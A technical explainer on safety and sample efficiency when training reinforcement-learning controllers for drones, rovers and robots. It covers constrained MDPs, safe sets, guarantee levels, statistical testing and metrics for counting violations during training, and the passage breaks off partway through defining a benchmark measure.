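# Sample efficiency and safety during training of learning-based controllers

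## What can go wrong while a controller is learning

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In a drone, for example, it reads position and speed and sets the motors. Engineers traditionally derive a controller from equations of the machine, but those equations can be inaccurate, for instance because nobody knows the mass of the payload or the friction of the floor. A learning-based controller partly makes up for this with data from the machine or a simulation of it. Much of the data usually comes from the controller's own attempts, and the early ones are bad and can break the machine or hurt someone nearby. How much harm accumulates depends partly on sample efficiency, meaning how few interactions with the system a learner needs to reach a given performance, and partly on what the learner is allowed to do in each interaction.

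### A drone learning to follow a path

*Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) describes a four-rotor drone that learns to fly round a circle of 1 m radius at a height of 1.15 m. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries commands, scores the results and shifts towards commands that score well. The drone's state is its position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation at one instant. An action is the command sent at that instant, and a policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. After each step, the software receives a reward, a number that is higher the closer the drone keeps to its path. An episode is one attempt, which ends early if the drone strays more than 1.25 m from where it should be. In a simulator the drone can then be reset without damage, but a drone that strays that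 far in a real room may hit a wall.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the drone got there. The learner does not know the probabilities, so it can improve only through exploration, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

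An older experiment did this on real hardware. In *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, began with random commands. At 50 commands per second, 394 data points from that phase (about eight seconds) were enough to fit a first model of the drone's motion, and a planner then used the model to fly the drone. Early flights reached extreme tilts, often while crashing, and the data from them helped later versions recover from steep angles. The method was sample-efficient, with a final model trained on 9,655 points, or a little over three minutes of flight, but the drone still crashed during training. Performance had peaked before the final model, partly because of the limited life of the hardware.

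A controller that explores at random without prior knowledge has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable, as García and Fernández (2014) point out in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their test problems, hovering a helicopter, visiting such a state means crashing.

Controlling a system well can conflict with learning how it behaves, a problem that predates reinforcement learning. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory of dual control, in which every input to a poorly known system both steers it and yields information about it. He showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the best compromise, though the computation is often impractical. Safety during exploration became a separate subject later. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García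 and Fernández (2015) divided the field into methods that change the objective and methods that change the exploration, and noted that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions". Six years later, the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of papers to more than a thousand, and Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) put the work of control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers into one notation in *Safe Learning in Robotics*.

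### A budget, a probability, or a rule for every step

A plain MDP can represent a crash only as a low reward, which a high reward elsewhere can outweigh. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two apart. It adds a cost c, for instance 1 for every step the drone spends outside a permitted corridor and 0 otherwise, and a cost budget d. The task is then to find the policy that will

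maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and the sums run over one episode. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later steps count for less. E stands for the average over everything that chance decides: the starting state, the policy's random choices and the response of the system. A constraint violation is an event in which the system leaves its permitted states or inputs, or exceeds a cost budget. If it happens while the controller is still learning, it is a training-time violation.

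In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven common formulations, including the CMDP. They attribute the CMDP's popularity to convenience, since expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward and the same tools work on both. The CMDP is also the natural choice when harm adds up and only the total matters. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before the next charging station must stay below what the battery holds.

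A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits expected cost, and a policy can meet that limit with either frequent short violations or rare long ones. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps (ten seconds at 100 commands per second), each step outside the corridor has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and the budget is d = 10. One policy leaves the corridor for ten steps in every episode. Another stays inside for 99 episodes out of 100 and spends the remaining episode entirely outside. Both have an expected cost of exactly 10, so both satisfy the constraint.

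A per-step constraint requires the cost c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ with probability 1 at each t, where ξ is the largest cost allowed in a single step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires constraints to hold with certainty even during training, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as areas that need step-by-step limits.

The joint chance constraint lies between the two. It caps the probability that the system leaves its permitted states at any point in the episode: P(violation at some step) ≤ δ. With δ = 0.01, the policy that fails in one episode out of 100 meets the constraint, but the one that briefly leaves the permitted states in every episode does not.

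A tight enough budget on the expected number of violating steps can replace a chance constraint. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds that expected number, so keeping the number at or below δ keeps the probability there too. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use a conversion of this kind in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* and stress that a policy can meet the chance constraint without meeting the budget. For example, if a policy leaves the corridor in one episode out of 1,000 and stays out for all 1,000 steps of that episode, its violation probability is 0.001, a tenth of the limit δ = 0.01, but its expected number of violating steps is 1, a hundred times the limit. The conversion therefore rules out some acceptable policies. Mestres and colleagues accept this because learning tended to stall when they trained directly on the yes-or-no event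 of leaving the permitted states, possibly due to the sparse signal.

It also matters whether a stated probability applies to a step or to an episode. Suppose a controller has a 99% chance of being within the constraints at each step. If violations were independent, only about one in 23,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would be free of them, but if they all fell in the same few episodes, 99% of episodes could be free of them. The per-step probability alone does not show which is the case. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes the same point about averages over time, that a high average probability of being in the permitted region is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole episode.

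### Permitted now, lost already

All of these constraints apply to the system's position. Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall at 4 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² at most. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, which gives 1.6 m. One metre from the wall, the drone still satisfies every constraint, but no command can prevent a collision. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s.

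The safe set contains the states from which some sequence of inputs keeps the system within its constraints from then on. For a drone flying toward a wall at speed v with maximum deceleration a, these are the states in which its distance x from the wall is at least v²/(2a). Under full braking, x and v²/(2a) shrink at the same rate, so a drone that starts in this set can always stay in it. A set is called control invariant if, from each of its states, some input keeps the system in the set. The safe set is the largest control invariant set within the permitted states, but designers often have to settle for a smaller one that they can compute. Usage varies. Mestres and colleagues, for example, call the permitted states themselves the safe set, which would include states in which the drone has not yet hit the wall but can no longer stop in time.

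Computing the set requires knowledge of the dynamics, which a learner initially lacks. If the drone's braking is known only to be between 4 and 6 m/s², the set must be computed using 4, and the required distance at 4 m/s grows from 1.6 m to 2 m. Brunke and colleagues call this cautious version a robust positive control invariant set, meaning that some policy keeps the system inside it despite every model error and disturbance within a stated bound. Part of that bound reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. Exploration that starts well inside the set can therefore make later flights less restricted. For example, a few braking tests far from the wall might show that the drone brakes at more than 4.8 m/s², and it could then fly closer.

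### Three claims that sound alike

The definition of "safe reinforcement learning" in García and Fernández's survey covers safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so calling a method safe can mean that it respects those constraints during learning, during deployment, or during both.

A finished controller can be safe no matter how much damage its training caused. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, built a drone solely to collide with objects, crashed it 11,500 times, and trained a navigation policy on the recordings. They report that the policy navigates well through cluttered spaces with moving people. The safety test in the 2026 circle-flying work also covered finished candidates rather than their training. A candidate needed failure and arena-exit rates below 1% at each of three battery voltages before any hardware evaluation.

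Safety during training can also mean that the average training episode is safe. This average can hide early failures. Fifty crashes in the first hundred episodes and none in the next nine hundred average out to 5%, but anyone nearby during the first hundred was exposed to a 50% crash rate. A stricter definition requires every intermediate policy to keep its expected cost within the budget. Mestres and colleagues prove a result of this type. If the initial policy meets the constraint, then with high probability each later policy exceeds it by no more than a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes per update. They acknowledge that their experiments use fewer episodes per update than the theorem requires. They trained in simulation, so the violations they counted during learning harmed nobody.

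Even the strongest claim about training, that every step is safe, does not guarantee that the finished controller is safe. If a safety filter checks each proposed input during training and changes any that could lead to a violation, the learned policy may never stop proposing bad inputs. Brunke and colleagues note that the filter and controller are usually designed separately, and that the controller may keep pushing against the constraints as a result. If the filter is removed after training, the record of perfect safety no longer applies.

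### What each strength of assurance requires

Any of these claims can be stronger or weaker. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of strength, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same division. Each constraint here has the form c ≤ 0 at every step.

Soft encouragement penalizes constraint violations but does not prevent them. The designer relaxes the constraint to c ≤ ε and adds a penalty that grows with ε. Brunke and colleagues also place the CMDP's expected-cost budget at this level, since it limits only the average total. The method is attractive because it needs no model of the system. However, the learner finds out what is dangerous from experience, so it can visit any state and try any action. Krasowski and colleagues warn that such methods can be unsafe, especially early in training. They recommend these methods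 where unsafe actions do no major damage.

A probabilistic guarantee requires c ≤ 0 with at least a stated probability p, so the designer needs a model with an estimate of its error. Typically the designer starts from a nominal model, which is the set of approximate equations available before or during learning. The designer then fits the remaining error to data and assumes some limit on how sharply the true dynamics can change between measured points. Many of these methods also need a starting policy or a small region already known to be safe, and they enlarge the safe region as data come in. Some unsafe actions will still occur. Krasowski and colleagues consider this level mainly useful for systems whose errors and disturbances cannot be confined within fixed bounds.

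A hard guarantee requires c ≤ 0 at all times. To provide one, the designer needs a model that covers all safety-relevant behavior of the real system, including whatever is still unknown about it. The model can be much simpler than the system if it errs on the side of caution. A check based on it may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues say this approach cannot be used without such a model. In their tests on an inverted pendulum and a simplified quadrotor, two small and well-understood problems, every method with a hard guarantee kept the system safe. Outside the laboratory, designers often weaken the specification so that a collision that another road user makes unavoidable does not count as a controller failure.

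Real systems usually mix the levels. Limits on inputs tend to be hard, since a motor has a maximum thrust, while limits on states may be soft. A hard guarantee holds only if the bound it assumes is correct. The 2 m margin protects any drone that brakes at 4 m/s² or better. A drone that manages only 3.5 m/s², perhaps because its battery is low, needs 2.3 m to stop and hits the wall, even though every step of the proof was correct.

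## How a shortage of data produces unsafe trials

A learner that is short of data has to act before it knows which actions are dangerous. Let pₖ be the chance that episode k contains a constraint violation. The expected number of episodes with a training-time violation is the sum of these chances over all K episodes of training:

E[episodes with a violation] = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K

The expected number of episodes with a violation is the sum of each episode's chance of one, even if the episodes influence one another. Suppose a drone's chance of leaving its corridor starts at 5% and falls exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 200 episodes. The sum is close to the starting chance times the decay time, 0.05 × 200, or about 10 violations. Suppose another drone learns twice as fast, with a decay time of 100 episodes, but explores more boldly and starts at 15%. It has about 0.15 × 100 =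 15 violations. Doubling the speed of learning reduces violations here only if the starting chance stays below 10%.

In experiments, faster learning has accompanied both more and fewer safety violations. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the algorithm that learned fastest on average also violated its constraint most during training. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), changing what the learner observes led to faster learning and fewer failures or lower constraint costs. As a first approximation, it is reasonable to assume that the chance of a violation in each episode falls during training. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports far fewer violations late in training, and in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) an ordinary learner's running total of violations flattened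 as it converged. But the chance may never reach zero, and if it levels off at 0.1%, every further 10,000 episodes will add about ten violations.

The sum also applies only if training continues after each violation. If the first crash destroys the drone, its chance of surviving training is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K), where each pₖ is now the chance of a crash given that none has happened yet. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a product of this kind as the learner's objective. For the drone that starts at 5%, the chance of survival is about 1 in 25,000. For a drone to have a 90% chance of surviving, its values of pₖ can add up to only about 0.1.

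### Two worlds that look the same

Without prior knowledge, no learner can both explore and be sure of avoiding harm. Suppose a drone has two untried commands, one that crashes it and one that completes the task. Until the drone tries one of them, the learner has the same data whichever command is safe, so its choice can't depend on which one is safe.

Let a be the probability that the learner tries command A first, and b the probability that it tries command B first. The drone crashes with probability at least a in the world where A is dangerous, and at least b in the world where B is. So in at least one of these worlds, the probability of a crash is at least (a + b)/2. If the learner is certain to try a command, a + b = 1 and this lower bound is 50%. A learner that is safe in both worlds must have a = b = 0, so it never tries either command and never completes the task.

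Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, quantify the resulting loss. Their learner makes T decisions, each in a situation at distance T from any it knows. Each time, it can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit to an existing policy. In one possible world, committing always earns 1, so a learner that never commits forgoes T. In the other, a single commitment loses LT − 1, where L is the rate at which rewards can fall as situations become less familiar. Whatever the learner does, its loss in at least one of the worlds grows in proportion to T.

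Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study learners that must eventually perform optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. Such a learner has to keep trying everything, so unless its environment offers near-maximal reward forever, it is eventually, with probability 1, either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer reach any state in which destruction is possible. The definition of optimality doesn't prevent this, because it compares the learner with the best policy from its current position, and a learner in a trap can still match that policy. They propose the more modest goal of matching a mentor who does the exploring.

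### Knowledge that separates the worlds

The argument does not apply if the learner has information that rules out one of the worlds or lets it tell them apart from a distance.

A controller may have a safe action to fall back on, such as hovering or landing. García and Fernández start from a safe but mediocre policy and add small random changes to its commands. Without these changes the learner would discover nothing new, but larger changes bring more risk. When the learner reaches a state unlike any in its memory, it returns to the original policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a similar fallback, switching to a known safe policy before a learned model's uncertainty grows too large.

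Repeating a known safe action does not show what other actions do, but having a safe policy allows some exploration if the constraint limits only average cost. Suppose the safest policy costs 4 per episode, the cost budget is 10, and no episode can cost more than 1,000. The learner can then take any actions in 6 out of 1,000 episodes if it follows the safest policy in the rest, because 0.994 × 4 + 0.006 × 1,000 is just under 10. The difference of 6 between the budget and the safest policy's cost is called the Slater constant. This margin does not justify exploration when a single bad episode could kill someone.

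Smoothness is another kind of knowledge. If similar actions have similar results, a safe trial provides information about nearby actions. Suppose a drone begins braking 1 m from a wall. It has stopped from 2 m/s within 0.4 m, and its designer knows that stopping distance grows by at most 0.8 m for each extra 1 m/s, up to 4 m/s. From 2.75 m/s it must then stop within 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1 m, so that speed is safe to test. If the drone actually brakes at 5 m/s², the test shows a stopping distance of 0.76 m, which makes 3.05 m/s safe to try next. The steps become smaller as the drone approaches its true limit of about 3.16 m/s, and none of the tests can hit the wall. The designer must know the figure of 0.8 beforehand for this method to work.

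A bound on the nominal model's error, such as a guaranteed minimum braking rate, directly rules out dangerous ways the system might behave. Such bounds sometimes come from Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function and its uncertainty at each point.

A learner can also avoid unsafe trials by getting outside help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe one that asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states, assuming that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one. Over time, the average gap between its performance and the mentor's approaches zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help. This result requires a limit on the complexity of the mentor's policy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without such a limit, a learner in the worst case either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

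### The need for a way back

Many exploration algorithms are proven to learn efficiently, but the proofs usually assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. A crashed helicopter violates this assumption because it cannot return to the air by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, contrast these algorithms with a novice pilot, who at first flies low enough to land safely by shutting the helicopter down.

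An exploration policy is called δ-safe if a system following it, when recalled at a random time, can return home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about the environment, and a single return policy has to work across that uncertainty. Suppose a rover knows that one of two roads leads home, but each is equally likely to be the right one, and it cannot turn back after choosing. A way home exists in either case, but the rover has only a 50% chance of taking it.

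This requirement differs from staying in the safe set. A rover at the bottom of a crater may be able to sit there indefinitely without violating any constraint, which puts it inside the safe set, but it can learn nothing about the land outside.

Finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check. They tested it on a simulated 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, where the rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Ordinary exploration soon left the rover stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by how much the entropy (uncertainty) of its height map fell.

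| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Even the cautious rover learned more than twice as much as the unrestricted one. Relaxing the requirement helped further, though at 0.70 the designer accepts up to a 30% chance of losing the rover. When the planner ignored uncertainty and used only the average of its beliefs about the terrain, a requirement of 0.98 did no better than having none.

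With human help, a learner can recover from some otherwise irreversible states. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds an action that lets the learner call a human to bring it back. This works for a rover stuck in a laboratory sandpit but not for one on Mars.

### Discarding unsafe actions after finitely many trials

If the system survives each violation, a learner can identify dangerous actions by trying them, and the question is how many trials this takes. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and sees after each trial whether damage occurred. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) extends its results. Action i causes damage with an unknown probability mᵢ. Exposure is the number of times the learner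 tries an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows.

If any chance of damage is unacceptable, the learner drops an action the first time it causes damage. It never drops a safe action, and it takes 1/mᵢ trials on average to drop an unsafe one, where mᵢ is the action's chance of causing damage in each trial. With an action that causes damage once in 100 trials, the learner therefore risks damage in about 100 trials but causes it only once.

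Often a small damage rate is acceptable, say up to μ = 10%. One instance of damage is then not enough to reject an action, so the learner uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which weighs evidence as it arrives. The test compares two possible damage rates for the action, μ and a lower rate μ − ε. With ε = 5%, damage is twice as likely at the 10% rate as at the 5% rate, so each instance adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to a running score. A clean trial is slightly more likely at the 5% rate, so it subtracts log(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.054. The learner discards the action when the score reaches log(1/α), which is about 3.0 for α = 0.05, so five instances of damage within the first 13 trials are enough.

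An action with a true damage rate above 10% pushes the score upwards on average, so the learner discards it with probability 1. If the rate is 5% or less, the probability that the learner ever discards the action is at most α. Keeping an action is never final, because the test continues for as long as the learner uses it.

The expected number of trials before an unsafe action is discarded grows in proportion to log(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε). Here kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates. With the numbers above, an action just over the 10% limit lasts for roughly 160 trials, about 16 of them damaging. The designer can shorten this in two ways:

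- **Raising ε to 8%** cuts the figure to about 40 trials, but the guarantee that safe actions usually survive then covers only those with damage rates of 2% or less.
- **Raising α to 0.2** cuts it to about 90 trials, but the learner may discard up to a fifth of the safe actions.

Detecting unsafe actions faster and with less exposure to them can mean losing the best action, which may be among those discarded. Castellano and colleagues saw the same trade-off in simulations with 1,000 actions. By contrast, a learner that looks for the best action has to keep trying inferior ones, and the number of these trials grows without limit. Even without a formal test for discarding actions, a learner can become overcautious after early failures.

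The 2021 work extends the approach to sequences of decisions, where damage may come long after the mistake. The learner marks a command in a given state as unsafe if it causes damage, or if it leads to a state in which every command already has a mark. For a drone flying at a wall, the first marks appear right at the wall. They then spread backwards, crash by crash, to the last point at which braking still works, which is the edge of the safe set. A drone that misses this point by a hair at 4 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² touches the wall about 0.8 seconds later, or 80 commands at 100 per second. With this delay as the lag L, the expected number of trials needed to find every unsafe pair of state and command is at most

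(L + 1) × (N/ρ) × log(N + 1)

where N is the number of pairs and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition. The number is finite but can be enormous, and the proof assumes that the learner can start a trial from any pair it chooses, which is easy only in a simulator.

Castellano and colleagues simulated a robot moving around an obstacle, with 28,224 pairs. The robot first spent two million episodes learning the marks, finding out where collisions happen by colliding. It then reached its goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training, while an ordinary learner reached it in 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because the learner accepts damage in exchange for information.

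### What it takes to demonstrate safety by testing

A designer may instead try to show that a controller is safe by running it many times without a failure. If its failure rate is p and trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because log 20 is almost 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who report operations without complications. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a robot could still have a failure rate as high as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, or 5.8% after 50.

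Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence means that a controller with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the controller has a 95% chance of being safe. The paper gives one death per 10 billion miles as an example of a target for self-driving cars. Demonstrating that rate with the same confidence would take about 30 billion miles without a death.

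The calculation assumes that p is the same in every trial and that one trial does not affect another. Robot trials often do affect one another, because many share a room, an operator or a battery. In a learning controller, p also changes with each update. Even if the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and 3,000 clean trials show at most that the average of these rates was below 1 in 1,000. The latest version's rate could be higher. If the learner changed its policy ten trials ago, only those ten trials test the current version, and ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of 26%. If the learner updates after the last trial, the newest version has not been tested.

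*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as evidence of reliability only if the software version stays the same. A designer can freeze the controller and test it, but showing that each of 200 successive versions has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 600,000 trials without a failure. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a check that needs less data, in which a new policy replaces the old one only if held-out data show with high confidence that it performs better. The new policy may still be less safe if the measure of performance leaves out the harm.

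Some safety evidence can carry over from one version of a controller to the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods that count a vehicle's earlier safe driving in favour of its updated software, provided there is good reason to believe the update was an improvement. That is hard to establish for a controller that is still exploring, since some updates make it worse.

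## Measuring safety during training

Researchers can't validate a controller that keeps changing with a test that takes thousands of trials, but its training produces a record of what the system did at each step and the penalty it incurred. They summarize this record in a few numbers, and their choice of numbers can change which of two learners looks safer.

Suppose four learners each train for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Every step outside the permitted region has a cost of 1, and the cost budget is 25 per episode. Learner A has a cost of 25 in every episode. Learner B alternates between costs of 35 and 15. Learner C has a cost of 250 in each of its first 100 episodes and none afterwards. Learner D has a cost of 24 in every episode except the 600th, when it spends all 1,000 steps outside the region.

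| Learner | Cost per step | Episodes over budget | Worst episode | Cost at the end | Start of first 50 compliant episodes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 | 0 | 25 | 25 | Episode 1 |
| B | 0.025 | 500 | 35 | 25 on average | Never |
| C | 0.025 | 100 | 250 | 0 | Episode 101 |
| D | 0.025 | 1 | 1,000 | 24 | Episode 1 |

The cost per step, or cost rate, is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. *SafeDreamer* (2023) gives it as

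ρ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T

where c₁ to c_T are the costs of the T steps. It suits harm that simply adds up, such as wear on a gearbox. It is the same for all four learners because it ignores when the violations happen and how they cluster.

Counting the episodes over budget makes D look almost perfect, because a disaster counts the same as a small excess. The cost of the worst episode shows how badly D can fail but not how often, and it tends to rise with the length of training because more episodes give more chances for something to go wrong. The conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes, is a compromise. For the worst 1%, it is 25 for A, 35 for B, 250 for C and about 122 for D.

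C looks best when judged by the cost of the final policy, although it did the most damage early on. A supervisor could use the time to first sustained compliance to decide how long to keep people out of the room, but that time depends on how many compliant episodes count as "sustained". A controller that breaks its budget in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of ten compliant episodes in a row and only a 0.6% chance of a hundred. The measure also doesn't count relapses, including D's.

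### When good episodes pay for bad ones

Learner B shows what can go wrong when researchers add up violations across episodes. Let Cₖ be the cost of episode k and d the budget. There are two ways to total the excess:

net violation = Σ (Cₖ − d)

violation without netting = Σ max(Cₖ − d, 0)

B's episodes alternate between 10 over the budget and 10 under it, so its net violation is zero after every second episode, even though half of its episodes break the limit. If the episodes under budget don't offset those over it, the total violation is 5,000 by the end of training.

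*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes between total constraint violation with and without netting for learners in a CMDP, where Cₖ is the expected cost of the policy used in episode k. With netting, episodes below the cost limit offset episodes above it, which the paper calls "error cancellations". A bound on the total without netting also bounds the net total, but the reverse is not true. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) do not consider such offsetting safe in practical applications. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain that a guarantee that allows offsetting covers only a mixture of the learned policies at the end, not the learning itself.

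Even without netting, bad episodes may not show up in the total if Cₖ is an expected cost or an average of measured costs. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports the largest cost recorded during training, but in most of its experiments each recorded cost is an average over 128 attempts. If one attempt had a cost of 1,000 and the other 127 had a cost of 10 each, the average would be about 18, which is below a budget of 25.

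Unsafe steps can also cluster within an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that a long stay in a forbidden region does more harm than a few brief visits and teaches the learner less than probing the region's edge. To compute their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each batch of episodes, divide it by the length of its episode, and average the results over batches. In their experiments, they report EMCC for each third of training, using only the worst 10% of batches.

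In one task with 50-step episodes, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, their EMCC values were 0.20 and 0.50, which correspond to about 10 and 25 consecutive unsafe steps. The true gap may be wider, because the maximum was taken over ten episodes per batch for CPO but only one for WCSAC, and a maximum over more episodes is usually higher. However, the values come from only three training runs per algorithm.

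EMCC can also mislead. Another algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, learned to go straight through the forbidden region, spending about 9 of its 50 steps there when the limit was 5. It violated the constraint in nearly every episode, but its EMCC was among the lowest in the comparison because each violation was short. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve.

Cost per episode can also look low because the episodes are short, since a robot that falls after 20 steps has little time to break a speed limit. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode early in training than the SAC-LB algorithm, but its episodes ended much sooner. When Eckel and colleagues accounted for episode length, TRPO-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB.

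### Deciding what to count

Counting violations requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. In simulated tests of robot manipulation, *Alpha* (2026) logged 124 violations under one condition, but they belonged to only two incidents, which lasted a total of 602 simulation steps. Merging violations up to 60 steps apart did not change the number of incidents, because each incident had continued without a break.

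Recording only whether an episode contained a violation can undercount violations. In one simulator that *SafeManip* (2026) used to test robot policies, episodes with any collision had between 3.1 and 4.5 collisions on average, so a yes-or-no record would miss most of them. *SafeManip* also divides violations by the number of situations in which one could have occurred. This changes which hazards look worst, since a robot may handle a rare hazard badly and a common one well. Both rates are useful during training, because the rate per opportunity shows what the controller has yet to learn and the rate per episode is closer to the harm that bystanders face.

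The number of violations reported also depends on which episodes researchers count. *CAPSULE* (2026) plots violations over training, but counts them in ten evaluation episodes after each update. Researchers often switch off the random variation that a learner uses to explore during evaluation, and the count can then miss violations caused by exploration. On a real machine, the evaluation episodes would also add risk.

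A count of failures during training can miss failures that happened earlier. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated legged robots with a second controller that takes over when the robot leaves a safe region. These robots had between 21 and 255 times fewer falls during training than robots trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no protection against falling. The comparison assumes that the second controller already exists. If that controller also learned by trial and error, its falls belong in the total. Daneshmand and colleagues make a similar point about learning from recorded data, which adds no new falls but relies on recordings that included failures.

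### From Safety Gym to CRAX

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) was the first standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Its robots had to reach goals, push objects or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Researchers could compare algorithms by cost rate over all of training as well as by the final policy's cost.

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for both control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers. It has three small systems: a cart balancing a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Safety Gym had constraints only on states, whereas *safe-control-gym* also allows limits on inputs, such as motor thrust. To compare safety, Yuan and colleagues plotted the fraction of time spent violating constraints against the amount of training data. Such a plot shows how quickly violations become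 rarer, but not how severe they are.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots, tasks and algorithms. Its main results give the trained policy's reward relative to PPO's and its cost relative to the budget, so a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit. These figures don't measure what happened during training.

*CRAX*, from June 2026, has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. It runs thousands of copies of the simulator at once on a graphics processor, at 25 to 180 times the top speed of *Safety-Gymnasium*. Every training run lasts 500 million steps, the budget is 25 per episode, and the main results average ten runs. It also adds two measures computed from the training curves. The first is reward efficiency:

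RewEff = 1 / (R* (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ R(t) dt

R(t) is the reward per episode after t steps, and the integral runs over training, from T₀ to T₁. R* is the best final reward on the task among the methods designed to respect the budget. A learner whose reward rises linearly from zero to R* over all of training scores 0.5, and one whose reward rises linearly from zero, reaches R* after the first tenth of training and stays there scores 0.95. Because R* depends on which methods are compared, adding one that raises R* lowers the other methods' scores.

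The second measure, cumulative violation, is the average excess over the budget as a fraction of the budget:

CumViol = 1 / (d (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

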